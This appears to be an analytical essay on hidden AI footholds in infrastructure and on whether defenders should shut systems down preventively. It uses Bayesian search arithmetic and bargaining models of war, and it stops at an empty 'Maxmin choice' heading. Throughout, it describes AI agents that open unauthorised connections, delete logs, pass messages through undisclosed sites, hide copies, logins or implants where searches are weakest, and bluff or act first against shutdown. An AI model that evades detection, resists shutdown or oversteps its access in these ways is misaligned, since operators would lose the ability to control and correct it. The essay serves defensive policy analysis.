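# Hidden AI footholds in infrastructure and the case for preventive shutdown

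## What hidden footholds are and why a clean search does not rule them out

A hidden foothold is anything that lets an artificial intelligence (AI) system act on a computer system, or return to it, after defenders have cut its known access. It may be an undiscovered copy of the AI, a password that still works, or code that does nothing until triggered. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. Once such an AI has had access to a network, defenders can remove every foothold they find and still not know whether others remain. This uncertainty matters because the surest ways to remove an unseen foothold also disable or destroy systems people depend on.

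Suppose a regional power company schedules maintenance with an AI agent, a language-model program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Engineers notice that the agent is opening connections its work does not require. They stop it, revoke its account, and disconnect the machines that open breakers and regulate voltage (the control network) from the offices and the internet. Investigators spend three weeks on logs and disks and find nothing more. Meanwhile, crews run the substations by hand, which is slow and costly, and the managers must decide whether to reconnect the control network.

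The company is invented, but the elements of its situation are real. In July 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and international partners published a guide on how infrastructure operators can isolate their control systems during a cyber incident. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asks operators to plan for a worst case in which intruders already have a foothold in the control network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Human intruders have gained such footholds. ITPro's *300 days under the radar* reports that one group probably had access to the network of a local electric utility in Massachusetts for more than 300 days. The intrusion was discovered in 2023, while the utility was installing new security tools.

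### Copies, credentials and dormant code

The footholds investigators are looking for could take several forms, which differ in what they need to last and what they let an AI do.

A hidden copy is a stored or running instance of the AI's weights that defenders don't know about. The weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model. A stored copy needs only disk space. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a single ordinary drive. Copies are hard to count even when nothing has gone wrong, because developers normally train a model as many instances on many chips and save many checkpoints along the way.

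Persistent access consists of credentials, accounts or altered settings that still work after an intruder has apparently gone. It lasts until a key expires, an administrator deletes the account or someone restores the setting. Much of it builds up without hostile intent. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports figures from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of AI agents at its customers' sites. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days yet kept their access, and 19% used keys or tokens that never expired. A vendor's customers are not a representative sample, and some of the idle agents run only once a quarter. Even so, the figures suggest that an investigator will find a lot of forgotten access in an ordinary company and will have to work out which of it matters.

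A dormant implant is code left in a system that stays inactive until a trigger occurs, such as a date or an outside signal. A clean reinstallation or a new disk will usually destroy it, because it depends on the host staying unchanged. It can do damage even if no AI is running anywhere, because its instructions are already in place. Governments know this pattern from human adversaries. NCSC New Zealand's *Advice for isolating vital systems* (2026) warns that state-sponsored groups "pre-position for disruptive and destructive effects" in infrastructure, to be ready for a crisis. Where a company runs AI agents, an implant could be in many places besides the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists memory databases, plug-ins, start-up prompts and tool settings among the places to examine, and cautions that comparing model weights alone can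 miss the most likely ones.

A stored copy and a working login pose very different threats. Weights on a disk do nothing until someone or something loads them onto suitable processors. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) can run on a cluster of only a few, but few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs today. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in their own experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, though they expect it to loosen. A power company's control machines would probably make poor hosts. But a copy has all the abilities of the original, can be stored in any country, and remains usable for as long as the disk does.

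A login takes effect within seconds, but it gives only the account's permissions and is useless without an AI running somewhere to use it. That AI could be a hidden copy or a model rented through a provider's interface. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent running its own weights needs its own computing hardware, whereas an agent using a rented model can operate from a consumer laptop with an internet connection. For the managers, a surviving login is therefore the urgent, local danger, while a surviving copy is a slower one that may be outside their network.

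The remedies also differ. The company can change every password and cancel every key without knowing which ones the agent held. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends starting by revoking credentials and cutting outside connections, because these steps work even when nobody knows where an implant is. No comparable remedy exists for copies, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. The kinds of foothold can also support one another. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers the possibility that a hostile system leaves dormant clones on scattered devices, and that these clones restart once defenders relax their measures.

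### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

One unexplained account with recent activity is enough to show that a foothold exists. To show that none exists, investigators would need a complete list of the places where a foothold could be, a search method that works in each of them, and trustworthy records going back to the first day of the agent's access.

Each of these tends to have gaps. Barnett observes that surveillance of a developer may begin after the weights have already left. Bollinger and colleagues conclude from interviews with 14 practitioners that an agent leaves fewer traces visible from outside as it moves from cloud services to local hardware, and that a rogue agent's use of computing power is hard to tell from legitimate automated traffic. They add that nobody has yet tested their methods on a confirmed case. Records can also disappear. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid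 hacking traces on government sites* reports that OpenAI's agents deleted access logs in 2026 and that the forensic firm involved could not establish whether they meant to hide anything. Computer security has long faced this difficulty. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a CISA official telling reporters about the Chinese-sponsored group Salt Typhoon, "We cannot say with certainty that the adversary has been evicted." He explained that his agency still did not know the scope of the intrusion.

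A search that finds nothing is nevertheless evidence, and its weight can be calculated. Let *q* be the probability, before the search, that a foothold exists. Let *s* be the search sensitivity, the probability that the investigation finds a foothold if there is one. The residual probability, which is the probability that a foothold exists after a search has found none, is then:

residual probability = *q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *qs*)

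The formula follows from the two ways a search can come back clean. Either a foothold exists and the investigators missed it, with probability *q*(1 − *s*), or no foothold exists, with probability 1 − *q*. These probabilities add up to 1 − *qs*, and the residual probability is *q*(1 − *s*) divided by that total. The formula assumes that investigators never report a foothold that is not there.

If 100 of a thousand power companies in the position described above have a foothold, *q* is 10%. Investigations with a sensitivity of 90% would find 90 of the footholds and give the other 910 companies a clean report. Ten of those 910, or about 1.1%, would still have a foothold. With a sensitivity of 30%, investigators would find 30 footholds and miss 70, so about 7.2% of the 970 companies with clean reports would still have one. Managers who receive a clean report would read in both cases that the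 investigators found nothing, but the risk is more than six times greater at the lower sensitivity. The table gives the residual probability for some other starting points.

| Probability before the search (*q*) | Sensitivity 30% | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 41.2% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

A clean result can't reduce the probability of a hidden foothold to zero unless the investigation would find every foothold. If managers initially put that probability at 10% and want a clean result to lower it to 0.1%, they need an investigation that would find about 99.1% of footholds.

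### Why the sensitivity of a search is itself uncertain

Engineers can measure how well a test finds ordinary faults by planting known faults and counting how many it catches. This method is less reliable against an opponent that chooses where to hide, because testers plant examples only in places they think of, and the opponent may hide elsewhere.

How much a clean search lowers the probability of a foothold depends on where the AI chose to hide it. Suppose that probability was 10% before the search, and that there are two possible hiding places. The investigation would find a foothold 95% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. If the AI picked the well-searched place, a clean search lowers the probability to about 0.6%. If it knew enough about the defenders' methods to pick the neglected place, the probability falls only to about 9.1%. Investigators can partly protect themselves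 by spreading their effort, but they give up the chance of reaching 0.6%. If they had a 50% chance of finding a foothold in either place, the remaining probability would be about 5.3% wherever the AI hid it.

Investigators may not know even roughly what share of the traces they have found. According to The Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, six groups of independent investigators used various methods in 2026 to look for websites that OpenAI's agents had used as unauthorised message boards. All six found sites that the company had not disclosed, and their counts differed.

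Whether repeating a clean search helps depends on why the earlier search might have missed something. Suppose a search has a sensitivity of 30% because analysts can read only a random sample of the logs. If they draw a fresh sample each time, five clean searches lower the probability that a foothold remains from 10% to about 1.8%. A search would also have a sensitivity of 30% if it found every foothold on the company's servers but 70% of footholds would be elsewhere. In that case, the first clean search lowers the probability to 7.2%, and four more leave it there because they cover the same servers. Most real investigations probably fall between these cases. Hiring a second firm with the same scanning software adds little compared with what a team may find by examining backups, suppliers' accounts and network equipment for the first time.

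### Preventive action and the range of shutdowns

The managers may therefore consider acting against something that nobody has shown to exist. Writers on war and strategy distinguish preemptive action, taken because an attack seems imminent, from preventive action, which aims at a threat expected later. Operators who cut the connection after seeing unexplained commands reach the breakers would be acting preemptively, on a visible sign and with little time. Dismantling the control network after a clean search, because 7% seemed too high, would be preventive.

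A preventive shutdown disables an AI, or infrastructure it may occupy, to forestall a later threat that has not been proven to exist. It needs a stronger justification than preemption does, because there is usually time to investigate further, unless delay would strengthen whatever is hidden. It also differs from a classic preventive war between states, in which the rival plainly exists and only its future power or intentions are in doubt. The power company does not know whether it still has an opponent.

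The word "shutdown" covers measures of very different severity. A developer might suspend a model, or an operator might isolate a network. More drastically, a company might replace its hardware, or a government might order whole computing clusters or cloud regions to close. In the most extreme case, authorities would disable power or communications over a wide area. Gruetzemacher sorts such measures into three classes. Class 0 stays within a single facility, Class 1 restricts infrastructure such as data centres and networks, and Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, which would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 for cases in which humanity is about to lose control of its affairs, and would first require extremely high confidence in the facts. That is a standard for preemptive action, and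 a residual probability of a few per cent, with no sign of an attack, falls far short of it.

Some of these measures only contain an AI, which means they cut its ability to act or spread without removing it. Eradication means removing every foothold, so that defenders can safely lift the containment. The power company has contained its agent but cannot tell whether it has eradicated it. According to Gruetzemacher, reconnecting too early essentially undoes the containment. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that every foothold is gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would pay for it unless the damage had already approached an existential scale.

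People take three main positions on what to do under this doubt. Those who would shut down first argue that no promise or search can be trusted while a capable AI may still have a way back, and that waiting helps the side that is hiding. Those who would settle with the AI argue that it has the best information about where its footholds are, and that it will disclose them only if doing so leaves it better off than hiding them. Those who would contain and investigate first accept the drawbacks of prolonged isolation, and would destroy systems only where the evidence points to a foothold or where a careful search cannot reach.

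## The case for shutting down first: bargains that cannot be checked

Fighting destroys things both sides value, so two rivals who could foresee the outcome would do better to agree on it beforehand and share what the fighting would have destroyed. This argument is familiar to students of war, and it also applies to a forced shutdown of computing clusters or power networks, which would sacrifice things that both the humans and the AI value. Some settlement should therefore leave both better off. Anyone who wants to shut systems down before finding a foothold has to explain why the two sides could not reach such a settlement or could not rely on it.

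Most later work on this problem builds on Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which argues that rational rivals fail to reach a settlement for one of two main reasons. Either one side has private information about its strength or resolve and a motive to misstate it, or one side cannot commit to keeping the bargain. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Goldstein applies this analysis to AI and expects both failures to be unusually likely.

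### The range of acceptable deals

Fearon illustrates the basic model with two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Each can instead pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each ($50 in average winnings minus the $20 cost), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

Goldstein uses a version in which fighting destroys a share of the prize, as does Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Let *p* be the probability that humans win and *w* the share destroyed. Humans can expect *p*(1 − *w*) from fighting, and the AI can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*). Humans will refuse any deal that gives them less than their own figure, and the AI will refuse any deal that leaves it less than its own. The human share in an acceptable deal therefore lies in this range:

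*p*(1 − *w*) ≤ human share ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)

This is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. (Goldstein's text misprints the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*), which is what the AI expects from fighting.) The range is always *w* wide, because a deal saves what fighting would destroy. If *p* is 0.9 and *w* is 0.2, humans and the AI would both accept any deal that gives humans between 72% and 92% of the prize.

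To apply the model to hidden footholds, suppose the power company's agent was one instance of a much more capable AI that can negotiate with a government and resist removal. Fighting then means a preventive shutdown, or "strike", and *p* is the probability that a strike removes the AI for good. Footholds lower *p*. The prize is whatever both sides want, such as control over computing power.

The model relies on several assumptions, none of which would hold exactly. Humans and the AI each act as a single party that cares only about its expected share of the prize. They can divide the prize in any proportion, the winner of a fight takes everything that survives, and both know *w*.

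### Why doubt about footholds does not justify a strike

Let *w* be 0.2, and suppose a shutdown would succeed with probability 0.9 if the AI has no footholds and 0.5 if it has some. Humans do not know whether it has any, and put the probability that it does at *q*.

If they strike, they can expect 0.72 against an AI without footholds and 0.40 against an AI with them, which averages 0.72 − 0.32*q*.

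Humans could instead offer the AI 0.08, which is what an AI without footholds could expect from fighting. Assume that an AI accepts an offer equal to what it expects from fighting. Humans then keep 0.92 if there are no footholds. An AI with footholds expects 0.40 from fighting, so it refuses, and humans fight it at the worse odds. The small offer is worth 0.92 − 0.52*q* to humans on average.

A generous offer of 0.40 would satisfy the AI whether or not it had footholds, and would guarantee humans 0.60. The table compares the human share under each policy. Its first two rows use the residual probabilities calculated from a 10% starting probability and searches with 90% and 30% sensitivity.

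| Probability of footholds (*q*) | Strike | Small offer (0.08) | Generous offer (0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 7.2% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The small offer is better than a strike whenever *q* is below 1. If the AI has footholds, humans end up fighting it whether they make the offer or strike, but if it has none, the offer saves the 20% of the prize that a strike would destroy. When *q* is above about 0.62, the generous offer is even better than the small one.

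The small offer leads to conflict with probability *q*. Powell describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, because a larger offer is more likely to avert war but leaves less for the side that makes it. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal literature, explains that no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace when each side's strength is private information, because weak parties would imitate strong ones to get the larger share. In the example, guaranteeing peace would mean giving 0.40 to any AI, with or without footholds. When *q* is below 0.375, humans would do better to strike than to give up that much.

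Doubt about footholds can therefore lead to a conflict, but it gives humans no reason to start one. Advocates of an early shutdown need another argument, and the most important one is about what happens after the deal.

### Deals that the AI would later have reason to break

Suppose the two sides divide a prize twice, once now and once later, and the winner of a fight keeps the whole prize both times. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a shutdown succeeds now, and *p*₂ the probability that it would succeed later, after an AI with a hidden copy has had time to rebuild. Striking now gives humans 2*p*₁(1 − *w*).

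If they settle, the most they can possibly get in the first period is the whole prize. In the second period the AI is stronger. It can demand everything except what humans could expect from fighting at that point, *p*₂(1 − *w*). Striking now therefore beats any deal when:

2*p*₁(1 − *w*) > 1 + *p*₂(1 − *w*)

If *p*₁ is 0.8, *w* is 0.2 and *p*₂ is 0.2, shutting the AI down now is worth 1.28 to humans and the best deal is worth only 1.16, so they would do better to shut it down. This is true even though both sides agree about the odds in both periods and neither has any secrets.

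An enforceable deal would still leave both sides better off. If humans took 75% of the prize in each period, they would get 1.50 in total and the AI would get 0.50, compared with the 1.28 and 0.32 they could expect from fighting now. But in the second period the AI could expect 0.64 from fighting and would no longer settle for 0.25. Humans can foresee this, so they have reason to refuse the deal at the start. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later.

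Fearon argues that the declining side strikes because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it doesn't expect an attack. He finds this motive among German leaders in 1914, who worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect human prospects to worsen in the same way. AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up the development of their successors. Sudden gains worry him most, because Fearon's later work suggests that rational rivals can often keep renegotiating while power shifts gradually. A hidden copy reaching suitable hardware would be such a gain.

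By the same arithmetic, with *p*₁ at 0.8, a deal can match the strike once *p*₂ reaches 0.35. Humans therefore need an inspection system that keeps the later chance of a successful shutdown above 35%, even if the AI becomes stronger than it is today.

That threshold depends on who sets the later terms and how long the relationship lasts. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes the demands. In Powell's, the declining side makes the offers, so humans would keep everything except what the AI could gain by fighting. In the second period they would keep 1 − (1 − *p*₂)(1 − *w*), or 0.36 rather than 0.16. The next table shows the human total under both assumptions, with *p*₂ at 0.2 in every later period.

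| Number of periods | Strike now | Best deal if the AI sets later terms | Best deal if humans set later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Three | 1.92 | 1.32 | 1.72 |

Over two periods, a deal is better for humans than striking if they can dictate the later terms, unless *p*₁ is above 0.85. With a third period, striking is better whether or not they can dictate the later terms, because the generous terms humans get at the start count for less as the future lengthens. Powell shows more generally that, when the future is very long, the declining side prefers to fight if the drop in its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives a fight, exceeds the share destroyed, *w*. With *w* at 0.2, a drop of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

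These calculations assume that the AI's later strength is known. *Peaceful Uncertainty* relaxes this assumption by modeling states that estimate future power shifts from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the usual models predict.

Suppose, in the same example, that a foothold exists with probability *q* but does not yet help the AI. If it exists, *p*₂ falls to 0.2; otherwise, *p*₂ stays at 0.8. If the AI sets the later terms, the best deal over two periods is worth 1.64 − 0.48*q*, which beats the strike's 1.28 whenever *q* is below 75%. That threshold drops to 37.5% over three periods and to about 8% over ten. If humans set the later terms, and know by then whether the foothold exists, the threshold never drops below about 42%.

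A residual probability of 7.2% could therefore come close to justifying a shutdown, but only against an AI that would dictate terms for a long time. A forensic search can lower *q*, but a government cannot learn from it how long an AI's advantage would last or which side would set the terms.

Powell also describes a motive for striking that does not depend on a shift in power. Deterring an attack costs something every year, and over the long run the total may exceed the cost of trying to eliminate the threat. The power company has a similar recurring cost while its crews run the substations by hand. If isolation has no foreseeable end, replacing the network may be cheaper than staying isolated, even if footholds are unlikely. This supports planned replacement of particular equipment much better than it supports a shutdown with an uncertain result.

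### Footholds created in secret

So far we have assumed that the AI's strength changes without anyone deciding that it should. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power between states come instead from deliberate military investment. If a rival can see the investment, it will strike before the new weapons are ready. A state that knows this will not arm, so peace holds. If the rival cannot see the investment, the state may hope to finish arming before the rival can respond. The rival knows this too, and may start a preventive war without conclusive evidence that the state has armed.

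A foothold is an example of an investment that the other side may not see. In the earlier calculations, *q* was a number the defenders had to estimate, but in this kind of model the AI decides whether to create a foothold based on what it expects defenders to do. If humans never acted after a clean search, an AI could hide footholds at little risk. If they shut everything down after every clean search, before a foothold could be useful, an AI would gain nothing by creating one, and humans would be destroying systems that contained no footholds. A policy between the two leaves some risk of missing a foothold and some risk of destroying systems needlessly. Governments have made such decisions on incomplete evidence before, as in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

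Better detection helps in two ways here. It finds more of the footholds that exist, and it gives the AI less reason to create them. How good detection must be depends on what the AI stands to lose. Take the two-period example again, with the AI setting the later terms. Suppose humans demand everything in the first period and shut down at once if they detect a foothold:

- An AI that creates no foothold gets nothing in the first period and 0.36 in the second.
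- An AI that creates one and escapes detection gets 0.84 in the second period.
- An AI that humans catch faces a shutdown now, from which it can expect 0.32 in total.

This AI loses only 0.04 if it is caught and gains 0.48 if it succeeds, so it would take the risk unless the search sensitivity, *s*, were above about 92%. If humans instead left the AI 20% of the prize in the first period, it would have more to lose, and a sensitivity of about 67% would deter it. Humans would then keep 1.44 over the two periods, more than the 1.28 they could expect from striking. An AI that expects to lose almost everything anyway has little reason to avoid detection, so a very harsh policy can increase the number of footholds investigators have to look for.

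This reasoning assumes that the AI can estimate how sensitive the defenders' search is and that the defenders would carry out their threat. It also assumes that the AI has no foothold when the policy is announced. Defenders investigating an incident are usually too late to deter the foothold they are looking for, but they may deter the next attempt.

### The advantage of moving first

The AI would also learn from an offer that defenders suspect footholds and are considering a shutdown. If it still had access somewhere, it could prepare. In the first worked example, suppose this warning cuts the chance of a successful shutdown against an AI with footholds from 0.5 to 0.3. The small offer is then worth 0.92 − 0.68*q*, and an unannounced strike is better once *q* exceeds about 0.56. The generous offer would also have to give the AI more, since an AI with footholds could now expect 0.56 from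 fighting. Humans would do best to strike without warning when *q* is between about 0.56 and 0.88.

A warning effect this large can therefore justify a strike, but only when footholds are already more likely than not. If the probability of footholds were 7.2%, the small offer would still be worth 0.87, compared with 0.70 for the strike.

Fearon explains the underlying problem using the example of two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to an open gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They cannot build trust through repeated dealings, because whoever trusts wrongly is killed. An AI facing deletion is in much the same position.

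Suppose humans win with probability 0.9 if they shut systems down by surprise and 0.6 if the AI acts first, and that conflict destroys a fifth of the prize (*w* = 0.2). Humans will keep the peace only if it gives them at least 0.72 of the prize, and the AI only if it gets at least 0.32. These shares add up to 1.04, more than the whole prize, so under any deal at least one side would have reason to attack. With *w* at 0.2, this happens whenever the gap between the two probabilities exceeds 25 percentage points.

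Baliga and Sjöström describe how fear can make matters worse. A party that wants only security may attack because there is a small chance that its opponent is bent on attacking. The opponent can reason the same way, so two parties who would both prefer peace end up fighting.

Fearon nevertheless doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 had an extreme belief in the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then, and the advantage became a concern only late in the crisis. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so aggravate other problems. The advantage also shrinks when defenders contain the AI before they open talks. The power company's agent can do little with a warning inside a network that the engineers have already disconnected, so the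 danger comes from copies or access outside it.

### Why an AI's word about its footholds proves little

Fearon shows why defenders should not change what they do because of a claim that the AI loses nothing by making. This applies to the AI's claims about the footholds it created, even though it knows more about them than anyone else. In the first worked example, an AI without footholds could raise its share from 0.08 to 0.40 by claiming to have some. An AI with footholds might deny having any, to stop the search or to keep them until it was stronger. If humans treated one answer more favourably, every AI would give that answer, and humans would learn nothing from it.

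Diplomats face the same difficulty. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected some bluster from St Petersburg and gave such warnings little weight. The warnings were sincere, but Russia would have issued them even if it had been bluffing.

An AI that proves it has a foothold is more convincing than one that only claims to have one, but the proof also helps defenders remove the foothold. Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia shows how this problem can prevent an agreement. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan's leaders knew how much their army had improved and had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses. They were willing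 to compromise, and Russia might have offered better terms if it had been better informed. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said it was stronger than Russia thought, and Japan would have reduced its chances by explaining how it planned to win.

An AI with a single foothold would face a similar choice. If it had several, it could sacrifice one as evidence, but humans would still not know how many were left. They might raise their estimate of *q* for the rest of the network, which would give them more reason to favor a shutdown.

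Pressure short of a strike may make some signals more informative. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state's goals conflict with its own. Limited containment gives the rising state less reason to feign cooperation, so real cooperation becomes more credible. In the model, this is enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war even when it expects a large shift in power. Preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the two states' goals are incompatible.

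How far this qualifies the case for a shutdown depends on the AI. Defenders who have watched an agent evade their controls know that its aims differ from what they intended, but they may not know whether those aims rule out every arrangement they could accept. On the other hand, an AI could cooperate within the contained network while a copy elsewhere did something different, a possibility that states seldom have to consider.

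### Goldstein's other causes of conflict

In the first worked example, both sides knew the odds in each case, but they might instead disagree about the odds. Suppose humans are convinced that there are no footholds and put their chance of winning at 0.9, while the AI knows that it has footholds and puts its own chance at 0.5. Humans then demand at least 0.72 and the AI at least 0.40. These demands add up to more than 1, so no deal can satisfy both. With *w* at 0.2, the bargaining range disappears whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.25.

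Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely because AI strength is hard to estimate. Developers measure AI systems with standard tests, but nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of victory, and several studies have found flaws in the tests. People understand little about how AI systems form plans, and the systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. They may also act far faster than any human can follow.

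Humans and AIs have no history of conflict to learn from. Human rivals have usually fought before, often over the same territory and with weapons both understand. A conflict with an AI might instead depend on access to information or control of large parts of the internet. An AI would also have an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses by human standards. For example, biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on it.

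Goldstein recognises that both sides might find the odds equally hard to judge and still settle on similar estimates, but he gives further reasons to doubt this. Humans and AIs may analyse evidence differently. Either may bluff, and a bluff is harder to dismiss when nobody has a reliable starting estimate. Some human leaders may also assume that AI systems can never be more than obedient tools and regard their own victory as certain. With *w* at 0.2, a government certain of victory would demand 80% of the prize and could not reach a deal with any AI that rated its own chances above 25%.

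Hidden footholds widen this gap in knowledge because the AI knows where it put them, while defenders have to search for them. But the AI may not know which of its copies defenders have deleted or which of its passwords still work.

More information does not always make peace more likely. Powell argues that Britain came to accept war in 1939 as it grew more confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede. Similarly, if an investigation establishes what an AI wants, or how much access it has kept, a government could conclude that no acceptable deal exists.

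Some bargains fail because keeping them would change the balance of power. Goldstein gives the example of an off-switch, which weakens an AI that agrees to it. A deal to disclose footholds has the same drawback, because once the AI has revealed them, humans can remove them and then demand more. Fearon gives a similar explanation for Finland's refusal to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939. The Finns feared that Stalin would use the islands to press for further concessions, and the Winter War followed. In a negotiation over footholds, the AI would have to trust the stronger party. The commitment problem therefore affects both sides, and an AI that expects humans to break their word has its own reason to hide or to act first.

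Goldstein also asks how a conflict would stay limited once it began. Human enemies often observe limits that both sides can recognise, such as a coastline, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. He illustrates the value of such limits with a game. Each side receives 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it receives nothing and the other receives 0.3. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only for a side that thinks its opponent is more likely than not to show restraint too.

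An AI might have no territory or civilians of its own, and its data centres may be inside human cities, so both sides would find it hard to say where a shutdown should stop. Defenders who disconnected one facility could find no obvious stopping point before closing a whole cloud region, particularly if each search could not rule out that a copy had moved beyond the area searched. Goldstein adds that the speed of AI decisions could rush humans into mistakes, and that leaders might make AI systems a scapegoat for economic trouble. He also proposes ways to make peace more likely, including limits on capability growth and legal rights for AI systems.

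### How strong the AI has to be

Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI systems with roughly human levels of power, acting alone or together. Much weaker systems might have goals that conflict with ours but would pose little risk. An AI vastly stronger than humanity could take what it wanted while losing almost nothing, so it would have no more reason to bargain with us than a person has to bargain with ants. In the model's terms, both *p* and *w* would be close to zero. There would be almost no range of possible deals, but a shutdown would almost certainly fail.

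The argument for acting early therefore applies only while the AI is weak enough for a shutdown to work and could realistically become much stronger if humans wait. If the power company's agent were only an ordinary maintenance program with a forgotten password, it would meet the first condition but not the second. A government that invoked the commitment problem would need evidence that a copy might have survived and evidence of what that copy could do with the time it gained.

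## Worst-case rules: how a small probability comes to justify drastic action

A second argument for shutting down first is based on treating a possible foothold as a hazard, like a crack in a dam, regardless of how an AI would bargain. The question is how likely the hazard must be for removing it to be worth the disruption. If people can estimate that probability, they can answer with simple arithmetic. Otherwise, they sometimes turn to rules based mainly on the worst case. Some of these rules give a foothold that nobody can rule out as much weight as one that investigators have found.

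### The probability at which a shutdown is worth its cost

Let *q* be the probability that a foothold remains, *L* the loss if the AI uses it, *C* the cost of a shutdown, and *e* the share of the risk that the shutdown removes. Managers who leave their systems running can expect to lose *qL*, assuming that the AI will use any foothold it has. Managers who shut them down pay *C* and can still expect to lose (1 − *e*)*qL*, because the shutdown may miss something. Shutting down is therefore the better choice when:

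*q* > *C* / (*eL*)

If *C* is 50 and *L* is 1,000, the threshold is 5% for a shutdown that removes all the risk. It rises to about 17% if the shutdown removes only 30% of the risk, perhaps because copies exist on machines the managers cannot reach.

In the earlier example of a thousand power companies, searches with 90% sensitivity left 10 footholds among the 910 companies with clean reports. That is about 1%, below the 5% threshold, and shutting down all 910 would cost 45,500 and prevent losses of 10,000. With 30% sensitivity, 70 footholds remained among 970 companies. That is about 7%, above the threshold, and shutting down all 970 would cost 48,500 and prevent losses of 70,000.

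In the next table, *L* stays at 1,000 and the cost varies. The first row might correspond to suspending one model, and the last to closing a cloud region.

| Cost of the shutdown (*C*) | Threshold if it removes all the risk | Threshold if it removes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 5% | 17% |
| 500 | 50% | No probability is high enough |

A large enough loss can justify drastic action at a very low probability without any special rule. If *L* were 1,000,000 and *C* were 50, the threshold for a complete shutdown would be 0.005%. Sunstein (2003), a legal scholar and critic of worst-case reasoning, accepts in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention. He adds that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average.

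The argument is stronger when the loss would be irreversible. The harm from a disaster ends once people recover, but a permanent loss of human control would take away everything people might otherwise have gone on to do. An insurer that misjudges one house can recover the money on the next thousand, but no later success could make up for losing control permanently. A 1% chance of such a loss each year compounds to about 63% over a century. Operators can usually restart after a needless shutdown, but they may have no way to correct a mistaken decision to wait.

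### When nobody can estimate the probability

The threshold helps managers only if they know whether they are above or below it. The power company's *q* depends on a guess made before the search and on the search's sensitivity, which changes with where the AI hides. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. In *'We simply do not know'* (2024), Sunstein considers how regulators should handle Knight's kind of uncertainty and includes AI among his examples.

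Partial knowledge may be enough to make a decision. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they don't know where in that range the benefits lie. Similarly, managers with a threshold of 5% should shut down if they know that *q* is between 6% and 20%, and keep running if they know it is between 0.5% and 3%. A range of 1% to 10% would leave them undecided.

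When the probability of a foothold is unknown, assuming even odds gives a result that depends on how the possibilities are listed. The probability is 50% if the list is "foothold" and "no foothold", but 75% if it is a copy of the AI, a login, an implant and nothing at all. Anyone who uses the first list must explain why they did not use the second. Sunstein calls this way of assigning unknown probabilities essentially arbitrary.

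Some economists deny that such uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, and managers who keep a network running do behave as if *q* were below their threshold. Sunstein replies that we can learn nothing about the actual danger from their behaviour, since an observer could also calculate probabilities from the choices of Sunstein's two Labradors.

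### Maxmin choice

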